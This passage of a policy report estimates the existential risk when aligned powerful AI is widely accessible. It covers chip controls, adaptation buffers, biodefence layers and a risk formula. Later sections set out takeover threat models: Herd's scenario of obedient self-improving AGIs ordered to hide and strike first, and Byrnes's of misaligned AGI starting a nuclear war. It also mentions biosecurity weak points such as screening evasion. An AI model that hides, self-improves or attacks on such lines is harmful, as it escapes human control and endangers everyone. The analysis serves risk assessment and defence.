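Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and every resale would have to be reported to the authorities. Inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. The chips could also detect that they had crossed a border without permission and shut down. The paper combines these controls with better protection of weights and stronger safeguards on public models. It also proposes an international agreement not to publish any model as capable as an expert virologist. Leading closed models have already reached that level on written tests. If open models trail them by as little in biology as in hacking, governments have only months to agree.

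In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that such misuse could be catastrophic but argues that controls of this kind get harder to maintain over time. She distinguishes policies aimed at the best models at any given time from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, so controls on a fixed capability would have to cover more and more developers.

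If a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips at first and the number falls tenfold each year, then after three years it takes ten, and the authorities have to watch everyone who owns ten or more. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because bombs depend on a scarce material.

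Toner's alternative is to use the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the wide availability of equally capable ones. She calls this period an *adaptation buffer*, because people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could use it to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or help utilities improve their computer security. They could lengthen it by modestly delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting access becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that society should also prepare for its spread.

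The two sides are closer than Toner's title suggests. She says Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly want to prevent the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely, but the April 2025 version of their paper calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" that gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner supports short delays and thinks chip controls could limit how many countries and companies can train the best models. The remaining disagreement is about how intrusive the controls should be and how long they should last.

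A harder problem for Toner is that the buffer may be too short. Open models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but new vaccines, factories and stockpiles usually take years. Toner acknowledges this danger, writing that if several threats arrived together within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". Her argument shows that permanent control of a fixed capability would be very difficult, but not that adaptation would be fast enough.

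### A treaty or a single winner

A halt to development would avoid this race by stopping new capabilities from appearing. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans AI training above a set amount of computing and supervises training just below it. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. To enforce these restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

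They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Only a global halt could last for decades.

The treaty would be of limited help here for two reasons. First, it lets people keep using existing AI, so it would have to take effect before anyone published a model capable of serious harm. Second, its main purpose is to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, so once researchers had solved alignment, fewer governments would be willing to give up the economic benefits of further progress only to prevent misuse and accidents.

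Some people in the industry want less than a halt. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government on 28 July to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might lengthen an adaptation buffer, but the request doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

In the most extreme case, one AI becomes so powerful that its controllers can stop anyone from building another, and N stays small without a treaty. Steve Byrnes objected to Nielsen that aligning an AI really is the goal if it will dominate all others, and his objection is strongest here. A dominant AI that served everyone might protect people permanently, without the constant upkeep that treaties and defences need.

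Nielsen thinks alignment work makes a single winner less likely, though he doesn't deny that the work would matter enormously if there were one. He expects that unless an organisation with aligned superintelligence achieves "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own, and some of their aims will conflict. He therefore prefers work that strengthens governance and defences outside the AI companies to work that makes those companies more powerful.

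Byrnes and Nielsen can both be right, but how much each argument matters depends on how likely one system is to dominate. The small gaps between today's models support Nielsen's argument. Those gaps could widen if the leading AI began to improve itself much faster than its rivals did, which would make Byrnes's argument more important.

Rival states might not let a country keep even a large lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country complete dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Moving the computers underground would make construction take three to five times as long and leave the project exposed in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual fear of sabotage could keep the peace, as nuclear deterrence has. But the standoff might also lead to war, so an attempt to reduce the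 risk from millions of users could itself cause a catastrophe.

### Ten controllers or a million users

Each of these measures leaves somebody with access, and the fewer people have it, the more power each of them has over everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, thinks that a small group in sole control of aligned AGI could have far more power than any existing technology could give it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

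Alignment makes this problem worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could disobey or change sides. AI that served only its controllers would do neither. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. If such a regime ruled the world, that would be an existential catastrophe.

To compare the two dangers, suppose that ten people control all powerful AI, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of trying to seize permanent power over everyone. National leaders would have the same rate if one leader among about two hundred countries tried to become a dictator each decade. That rate is probably too low for ordinary dictatorship, since Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Alberto Fujimori in Peru are only two of many examples, but it may be too high for an attempt to rule the world. Marcos and Fujimori also eventually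 lost power, so most attempts might not produce a permanent tyranny even with AI.

With ten controllers, there would be one attempt every 200 years on average. If one attempt in ten succeeded permanently, the existential risk would be 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the near-zero limit.

For a million users, the yearly existential risk from misuse is 1,000,000 × p × u × x. If u is 1 in 100 and x is 1 in 500, that comes to 20p before any defences. This equals the risk from the ten controllers when p is 1 in 40,000. The table shows the same calculation for a billion users and for takeovers that are less likely to succeed.

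| Share of attempted takeovers that become permanent | Yearly risk from ten controllers | A million users are worse if p is above | A billion users are worse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4 billion |

The estimates of p ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 million, with a middle value of 1 in 1 billion. Ten controllers are therefore more dangerous than a million users throughout that range. A billion users are more dangerous than the controllers in every row at the high value of p, and less dangerous in every row at the low value. At the middle value, the billion users are more dangerous only if no more than about 1 in 250 takeovers would become permanent.

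Wide access would look worse if misuse were more dangerous or if accidents were included. At the high values of u and x, misuse would be 150 times as dangerous. At the high value of p, a million users could then be worse than ten controllers unless at least 1 in 17 takeovers became permanent. At the middle value of a, accidents among a billion users would add an existential risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which exceeds the controllers' risk in the last two rows at any value of p.

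However, wide access would protect against tyranny less than the table suggests. The people who now have the best models and the largest data centres would still have them. Wide access would reduce the danger from those people only if AI helped everyone else resist them, and a lead of a few months might be enough to prevent that.

If access were limited to ten thousand vetted universities, hospitals and security firms, no small group would have a monopoly, and misuse by so few users would add little risk at any value of p in the range. Tiered access could achieve this immediately, but only until someone published an equally capable model.

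## Judging whether defences hold when access is wide

Once anyone can download a capable model, protection has to come from outside the AI. If the middle values of the earlier estimates are right, then about once every 17 years a billion users would produce a weapon or an accident capable of killing a million people. The number of these that became catastrophes would depend on d, the share that defences stop.

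### The balance can shift as both sides spend more

Political scientists often express the *offence-defence balance*, the relative ease of attack and defence, as a ratio of costs. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence is easier.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance between attackers and defenders can change as spending grows, even if both sides always spend the same amount. People who ask whether AI favours attackers or defenders often assume that this balance is fixed. In the paper's example of a border wall, an attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

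Their model of hacking works in a similar way. A program contains N hidden flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, while defenders find D at random and fix them. The attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, which on average number

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attackers have 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each side finds nine, and to zero if each side finds all ten. More effort by both sides helps attackers at first, because they find flaws that nobody has patched, but it helps defenders once few unpatched flaws remain.

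Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they could make hacking worse for years before making it rarer. The model leaves out new flaws, although companies write new code every day and AI may add flaws as quickly as it finds them. It also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but attackers and defenders who use similar AI will often find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation unclear, but expect defenders to win in the long run if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

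### Why biology may turn out differently from software

A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it and send a fix to millions of computers within hours. In September 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped cyber defenders on balance. It warned that this might not last, partly because the best models were becoming more expensive to run, which could favour rich attackers who concentrate on valuable targets.

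Defenders also have to use the defences available to them, since a hospital gains nothing from a fix it never installs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) presents a model in which the relative speed of attackers and defenders matters more than the number of attacks. Suppose an intruder has to get through ten layers of security and races against detection at each one. If he and the defenders are equally fast, he wins all ten races about once in 1,000 attempts. If the defenders are twice as fast, he wins each race a third of the time, and all ten about once in 59,000 attempts. The defenders could then withstand nearly sixty times as many attacks at the same overall risk. They can also slow him down, for instance by requiring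 a person to approve risky actions.

Protecting the world's population against a new disease is slow. New vaccines usually take years, and the disease spreads in the meantime. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a 2025 RAND study, lists only one factor in biology that favours defenders, their better access to tools and knowledge, and suggests that this advantage could erode. The evidence is thin, however, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites only one study for the view that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

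Better AI might not make up for the delay. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a defender whose very capable protein model still can't easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Finding a cure may be much harder than designing the toxin.

Masks and air filters, though, are something like the completed border wall, because they protect against almost anything that spreads through the air, including new diseases. A vaccine protects against only one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose another.

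Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, worked out what such equipment would have to achieve in the United States until drugs or vaccines were ready. They considered three severe threats:

- For a lethal disease that spreads quickly, they recommend storing enough reusable respirators for essential workers, and equipment that cleans the air in essential workplaces at a rate equivalent to 2.5 complete changes an hour.
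- For a disease that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, they would add genetic testing of aircraft wastewater at ten major airports and of daily nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.
- For an organism that persists in the environment, as mirror bacteria might, people would need shelters with filtered air and fully enclosed suits. These designs still need prototypes and basic research.

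Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defences against all three are plausible, and that some governments, and possibly philanthropists, could afford them. But this conclusion is about what the equipment could do if officials acted swiftly and the public mostly complied. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people refused to wear even simple masks.

### RAND's four lines of defence

Steph Guerra led RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026), a plan to prevent a pandemic-scale biological attack. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), it contains nine measures. These aim to control dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect misuse early, and respond to attacks quickly enough to deter them.

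The **information** line of defence includes the safeguards on AI models, which wide access largely removes. That leaves control over biological data and specialised design tools. Guerra told Axios that drug companies already keep much of theirs private, and that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities. She would let legitimate scientists apply for access to the most dangerous datasets, and RAND cites controlled access to human genome data as a precedent. In late 2026, much biological data is still freely available. New rules can't remove copies people already have, and a sufficiently capable AI might need less data.

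**Materials.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This *gene synthesis screening* is especially valuable when access to AI is wide, because it works regardless of where the customer got the instructions. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but a customer can look for one that doesn't. In an authorised test in 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

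AI also makes screening harder. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. That is a good result for a quick fix, but screening against a list only helps with dangers that resemble known ones. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that fixed lists will be inadequate once new organisms become relatively easy to design. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also warned in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening.

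**Early detection.** Real-time monitoring might reveal a suspicious pattern of purchases or questions before an attack. It works poorly against someone who uses an open-weight model at home and buys little. If he releases a pathogen, the next chance is to notice the disease while few people have it. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that the technologies for a robust defence are now largely available, and that AI can help with detection and developing treatments. But governments haven't yet joined these technologies into a layered system.

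**Response and attribution.** Treatments, masks and quarantine can contain an outbreak, and investigators can try to identify who caused it. Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but not a state with a weapons programme, though early detection and attribution might deter the state. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes "deterrence by resilience", which means convincing attackers that a biological attack would achieve little. The threat of punishment won't deter a cultist who expects to die with everyone else. He might still give up if he knew the attack would probably fail, but in his case the response matters far more for containing the outbreak than for deterring him.

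### When the layers fail together

If the lines of defence fail independently, their failure rates multiply. The first column of figures below shows made-up rates. The rate for information is high because access is wide. All four lines fail together in 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 4.8 percent of attacks, so d would be about 95 percent.

Now suppose that one attack in five uses a newly designed organism that defeats every defence, because it is on no screening list, monitors don't detect it, and stored treatments don't work against it. The last two columns split the attacks this way but keep each line's average failure rate the same.

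| Line of defence | Average failure rate | New organism (1 attack in 5) | Other attacks (4 in 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Materials | 30% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Early detection | 50% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Response and attribution | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| **All four fail** | **4.8% if independent** | **100%** | **0.9%** |

About 21 percent of attacks would now get through, more than four times as many as before, and d would fall to 79 percent. Testing each line of defence separately would show the same failure rates as before. Improving the lines against ordinary attacks would hardly help, because nearly all the failures come from the new organism.

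How realistic this weakness is depends on how well AI can design organisms. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) claims that adversaries can already design threats to evade monitoring systems and defeat stored treatments. CSIS was more cautious, judging that the most advanced AI was still considerably short of making new organisms easy to design, but that this ability might be closer than it seemed. A design made on a computer also may not work in a living host. Still, powerful AI would presumably be better at design than today's models, so the multiplied figure is too optimistic for the world this report considers.

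Physical defences help here because they don't share this weakness. If respirators and clean air stopped half of the attacks that got past everything else, including those with new organisms, the 21 percent would fall to about 10 percent.

### Why defenders might win anyway

Very few people would attempt mass killing, perhaps one in a billion each year, and nearly everyone else with access to powerful AI would want to stop them. Governments, hospitals and companies would have much more computing power than an attacker, and often newer models. They could work openly and share what they learned, while an attacker would have to hide from the police. Because this report assumes alignment has succeeded, defenders could also give AI a great deal of work without worrying that it would turn against them.

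Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this hope into a programme in 2023, which he calls *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. People would speed up the technologies that protect them, such as secure software, vaccines and better ventilation, instead of slowing all technology down. He prefers defences that don't put a central authority in charge, since that authority could itself become a danger. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes d/acc as the most canonical version of the idea and mentions OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense as an explicit attempt to advance it. The post also quotes Amodei, who thinks technology could conceivably shift the balance in biology towards defence.

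Buterin accepts that defence may not always be ready in time. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main protections belong where attacks arrive, as with spam filters and secure login systems, because a model often can't distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones. Their approach, which they call *resilience*, relies on many overlapping protections so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster, and it doesn't require keeping AI scarce.

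This argument is more convincing for fraud and most hacking than for a new disease, where the first failure might kill millions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to build protections. If powerful AI does a century of research in a few years, their advice may still be right, but institutions would have much less time to follow it.

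Numbers and wealth are good reasons to expect a high d, but they help more against some threats than others. A thousand AI systems can search a thousand programs for flaws at once, but they can't make a vaccine trial finish a thousand times sooner or persuade a government to buy masks for a disease that doesn't exist yet.

### What fire protection costs

Nielsen gives fire as an example of an attack that costs almost nothing but is expensive to prevent. One person can start a fire that causes millions or even billions of dollars in damage. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 percent of national income. Most of the protection is invisible because it is built into walls, wiring and streets. He adds that making safe matches would not have been enough, and he thinks the same is true of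 making safe AI.

Fire losses are small partly because spending on protection is so large, so spending five dollars on protection for every dollar lost doesn't show that defenders are losing. Encouragingly, great fires destroy whole cities in peacetime less often than they once did. But protection can work well and still let many fires through, and people may have to keep paying for it indefinitely. People also learned how to protect themselves from the fires they had already suffered, and they can't learn that way from a disease that could kill most of humanity.

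Most of the harm could happen while defences are still weak, even if they eventually stop nearly all attacks. Suppose defences stop 50 percent of attacks in the first ten years of wide access and 99 percent in the next ninety. If the number of attacks stays constant, d averages 94 percent over the century, but 85 percent of the catastrophes happen in the first decade. This is why the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, matters so much.

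### Superhuman AI that obeys anyone

So far the defenders have faced attackers who use AI to make a weapon. Seth Herd's 2024 post *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* considers a harder case, in which many people each command an AGI that can make itself more intelligent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will build AGI that follows orders, because this is easier than giving it good values and because people in charge like power.
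2. If progress is fairly gradual, a pivotal act to stop others from building AGI will be difficult, and attempting one could start a nuclear war.
3. If nobody succeeds in one, self-improving AGI will spread to more and more people.
4. Any of them can order an AGI to hide, improve itself and develop weapons until it can take over.
5. Whoever attacks first will probably win.
6. Eventually someone will attack, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

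Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once. In that game, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, and there is no later round in which they can retaliate. People who wanted peace would therefore lose to someone who didn't.

Herd cites two posts that reach similar conclusions. In one, *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argues that the need for a pivotal act depends on how AGI-driven conflict would work. It would be needed only if the decisive weapons favoured either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if people could build and use them cheaply or quietly. By Herd's account, Tyre finds this likely because an attacker can ignore every method that defenders can stop and use one they can't.

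Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* focuses on misaligned AGI that attacks before society has strengthened its defences, above all by triggering a full nuclear war. Herd thinks this is less likely because he expects alignment mostly to work. Successful alignment would stop AGI from launching such an attack on its own, but it would not prevent a person from ordering one.

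**Could an attacker hide?** Herd suggests an attacker could use automated factories that build more factories, underground or even away from Earth. Such a project might eventually be self-sufficient, but at first it would need outside chips, electricity and machinery. Other people's AI would be widespread, and some of it would be looking for such projects. A state with its own power stations and secret sites could hide far more than a cultist in a rented warehouse.

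An attacker who starts with less computing power than the defenders could catch up only if his grew at a faster rate than their combined total. Suppose he starts with a millionth of their computing power, and his doubles every month while theirs doubles every six months. He would catch up in two years. If he started with a tenth of their power, he would need only four months. Better algorithms might give him a sudden lead, but the defenders would be using AI to look for the same improvements with far more resources.

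**Would the first strike win?** A country that launches a nuclear attack expects retaliation, because its enemy keeps some weapons in submarines that are hard to find. Defenders with AGI could also scatter their computers and weapons. If retaliation remained likely, attacking first would not always be the better choice, so the situation would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Herd replies that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one, and that a superintelligence would find better methods than people can. He may be right, though one of his examples, making the sun explode, is far beyond any known technology. The threat of retaliation also would not deter someone who wants everyone to die, including himself.

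Herd's premises are therefore more plausible for a few states and leading AI companies than for millions of ordinary users. But they would apply to everyone if superintelligence discovered a weapon that was cheap, hard to detect and impossible to stop. Nobody can rule out such a weapon, although there is no proof that one exists.

Herd revised the argument within days. He came to think the danger was so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at considerable risk. This reverses much of the second premise. On this view, the disaster is less likely only because wide access is less likely, so the revision doesn't support the claim that wide access would be safe.

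He also concluded that humanity could survive if a handful of governments controlled superintelligent systems, but not indefinitely. A simple calculation supports this, assuming attacks succeed. If each of five governments had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack within a century would be 39 percent. His remaining hope was that the first people with AGI would declare a worldwide halt, share the benefits, and use their obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values. He did not think any of the solutions readers suggested would work.

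### Watching everyone

If no defence can stop an attack once it is under way, the remaining option is to stop people before they begin. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts an official if someone seems to be doing something dangerous. He suggests that a vulnerable world might need such a system to survive, but does not say that governments should build it now.

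Herd considers a similar system, run by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people who direct them. He mentions Steve Omohundro's proposal to protect privacy with publicly inspectable encryption, but doesn't know whether it is possible.

Such a system could raise d a great deal. It might also prevent accidents, since a camera could show that an air filter was missing. False alarms would be a burden, though perhaps a manageable one. If the system watched a billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, officials would have to investigate 1,000 innocent people a day. At the middle value of p, that would be 365,000 false alarms for every real attempt. An error rate of one in ten thousand would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

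The greater danger comes from the people in charge, and Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could help a despotic regime entrench itself. A government able to stop anyone from making a virus could also prevent organised opposition. Even a small yearly chance of permanent tyranny is enough to exceed the near-zero limit, as in the calculation for ten controllers of AI. Dividing control among several countries and letting outsiders audit the system would lower that chance, but each country would then have to trust its rivals with recordings of its own citizens.

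Universal surveillance also changes the claim being examined, which is that unchecked access is safe. If officials watch everyone who uses powerful AI, N is small and the risk may be low, but people no longer have unchecked access.

### A range for d

Because d measures protection, a higher value means lower risk. The last row is for a case where a billion people have access and attempts, uplift and accidents take their middle values.

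| | Weak defences | Middle | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | **20%** | **80%** | **99%** |
| Situation it describes | AI lets most attackers design around screening and treatments, and responses come late | Several lines of defence work, but they share a weakness | Nearly all suppliers screen orders, and clean air and respirators protect most people from any airborne disease |
| Average wait for a catastrophe | 21 years | 83 years | 1,700 years |

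The middle value is close to the result from the example with a shared weakness, so it depends on made-up failure rates. A lower figure would make sense for the first years of wide access, before governments had built many defences. The highest value is technically plausible if Patel and colleagues are right about physical defences, but it also requires governments to pay for them in advance and people to use them.

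Accidents may need a different value of d, because screening for malicious customers and the threat of punishment do little to prevent honest mistakes. With the illustrative rates above, response alone would stop 60 percent of accidents. On the other hand, nobody would have designed an escaped disease to defeat treatments. The estimate of a came from accidents that had got past the defences of their time, so for accidents d should count only the improvement in defences since then.

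The range doesn't include the risk of a takeover by someone with a self-improving AGI. Defences against disease would do almost nothing to stop such a takeover, and humanity would be much less likely to recover from it. This risk belongs with seizures of power, which the six quantities don't cover.

If x is 1 in 500, and counting only misuse and accidents, there could be one catastrophe every 200 years before the existential risk exceeded the near-zero limit. With everything else at its middle value, defences would have to stop about 92 percent of working weapons and serious accidents to keep catastrophes to that rate.

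## Combining the estimates into a figure

Multiplying the six quantities together gives the yearly existential risk from misuse and accidents:

r = N × (p × u + a) × (1 − d) × x

The bracket is the chance that one person with access creates a threat to a million lives in a given year, either through a deliberate attempt (p) that works (u) or by accident (a). Multiplying by N, the number of people with access, gives the number of such threats a year. Defences stop a share d of them, and the rest, 1 − d, become catastrophes. A share x of the catastrophes are existential.

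If r stays the same every year, the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is

1 − e^(−100r)

When r is small, this is almost exactly 100 times r. When r is large, it approaches 100 percent without ever passing it.

### Two worked cases

| | A million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1 million | 100 million |
| p | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| u | 1% | 10% |
| a | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
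| d | 90% | 90% |
| x | 1% | 10% |
| Working weapons and serious accidents a year | 0.011 | 11 |
| Catastrophes a year | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
| r | 0.000011 | 0.11 |
| **Existential risk over a century** | **0.11%** | **99.998%** |

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. In both, p is ten times the high estimate reached earlier, and in the second, a and x are also about three times their high estimates. The cases show how quickly moderate changes compound. The second has a hundred times as many users as the first, each user is ten times as likely to create a threat, and catastrophes are ten times as likely to be existential. Together these changes multiply the yearly risk by 10,000, which raises the century's risk from just above the near-zero limit to near certainty.

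The second case also assumes that people never react, so access stays open even though a catastrophe kills at least a million people about every eleven months. Governments would probably try to end wide access after the first one. If they succeeded at once, the existential risk would be about 10 percent, the chance that the first catastrophe was existential. If they succeeded only after the third, the risk would be 27 percent. Both figures are far above the limit, and ending access would be hard once people had downloaded the weights.

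### Which inputs matter most

The middle estimates from the earlier sections give a less dramatic result. With a billion users, p at 1 in a billion, u at 1 in 100, a at 1 in 20 billion, d at 80 percent and x at 1 in 500, r is 0.000024 and the existential risk over a century is 0.24 percent, or about 1 in 400. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | From the most to the least favourable value | Century's risk, most favourable | Century's risk, least favourable |
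|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 million to 8 billion | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| p | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 million | 0.20% | 4.1% |
| u | 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.20% | 0.6% |
| a | 1 in 1 trillion to 1 in 300 million | 0.04% | 12.5% |
| d | 99% to 20% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| x | 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 100 | 0.01% | 3.5% |

The accident rate can raise the result most, although people argue about it much less than about terrorists. At the middle values, accidents make up five of every six threats. If nobody attempted mass killing, the century's risk would fall only from 0.24 to 0.20 percent. In the million-user case above, however, misuse makes up ten of every eleven threats, so a lower p would reduce the risk a great deal.

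By contrast, N, 1 − d and x each multiply the whole risk, so halving any one of them halves r, whatever the other values are. Improving defences cuts the risk by a larger proportion when they are already good. Raising d from 90 to 99 percent cuts the risk by 90 percent, while raising it from 20 to 29 percent cuts it by only about 11 percent.

The formula uses the same x for accidents and attacks, although x is probably lower for accidents. If accidents were a tenth as likely as attacks to end humanity's prospects, the middle result would fall to 0.06 percent. That is below the near-zero limit, so a reasonable change to one guess would reverse the answer.

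The risk of existential catastrophe ranges from about 1 in 100 million a century, with all six inputs at their most favourable values, to practically certain, with all six at their least favourable. Neither combination is likely unless the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Risk over time

Treating the yearly risk, r, as constant simplifies the calculation. If r changes from year to year, the century's risk is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the sum of the hundred yearly figures.

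Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in the first year. If it stays there, the risk over a century is 63 percent. If it falls by a tenth of its value each year, the century's risk is 9.5 percent. If it halves each year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 2 percent, so the century's risk is about 2 percent. Estimates that start from the same first-year risk can therefore differ about thirtyfold over the century, depending on how fast the risk falls.

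Much slower changes would matter for the middle estimates. If the yearly risk started at 0.000024 and fell by 2.5 percent a year, the century's risk would be 0.09 percent, just inside the near-zero limit. If it rose by 2.5 percent a year, the century's risk would be 1 percent, ten times the limit. The yearly risk would fall if defences improved faster than the number of users and the power of their AI grew. People who expect superintelligent help predict this, but their case depends on when the help arrives, because later improvements can't remove the risk from earlier years. If the first year's risk is 1 percent, that year's risk alone is ten times the limit for the whole century.

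### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasts can help check the sums, but they measure different things. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that most estimates of AI risk aren't directly comparable because people define the outcome differently. None of the forecasts below estimates existential risk in a world where alignment has succeeded and powerful AI is widely available.

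The most relevant study of epidemics is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but further tests found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025.

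These figures are for a large epidemic, not an existential catastrophe, and their threshold of 100,000 deaths is a tenth of the one used for a catastrophe here. By the earlier rule of thumb, each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely, so 1.5 percent a year would become 0.5 percent for a million deaths. The middle estimates above imply 1.2 percent a year, which is fairly close given how rough both figures are. It makes sense that the forecast is lower, since few forecasters would have pictured a billion people with unchecked access by 2028.

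If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert in the study put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent, almost back to its starting level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, these safeguards included keeping the best models' weights closed, making the models resistant to jailbreaks, and requiring screening of DNA orders and customers. Wide access removes the protections on the models and leaves only the screening, so the 0.4 percent figure supports limiting access more than it supports the claim that open access would be safe.

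Later evidence lowered the estimates slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before and after Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only about 5 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40 percent. After learning the results, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak (including laboratory accidents as well as attacks) in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

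Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate rose only to 0.7 percent, a little more than double the original. In the formula, that would make sense if the extra help applied to about a third of the risk and the rest came from accidents and people who already have the skills.

### A model with similar factors

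*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses a model much like the formula, but only for the risk that an individual or tiny group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release would spread, and the number of deaths if it did.

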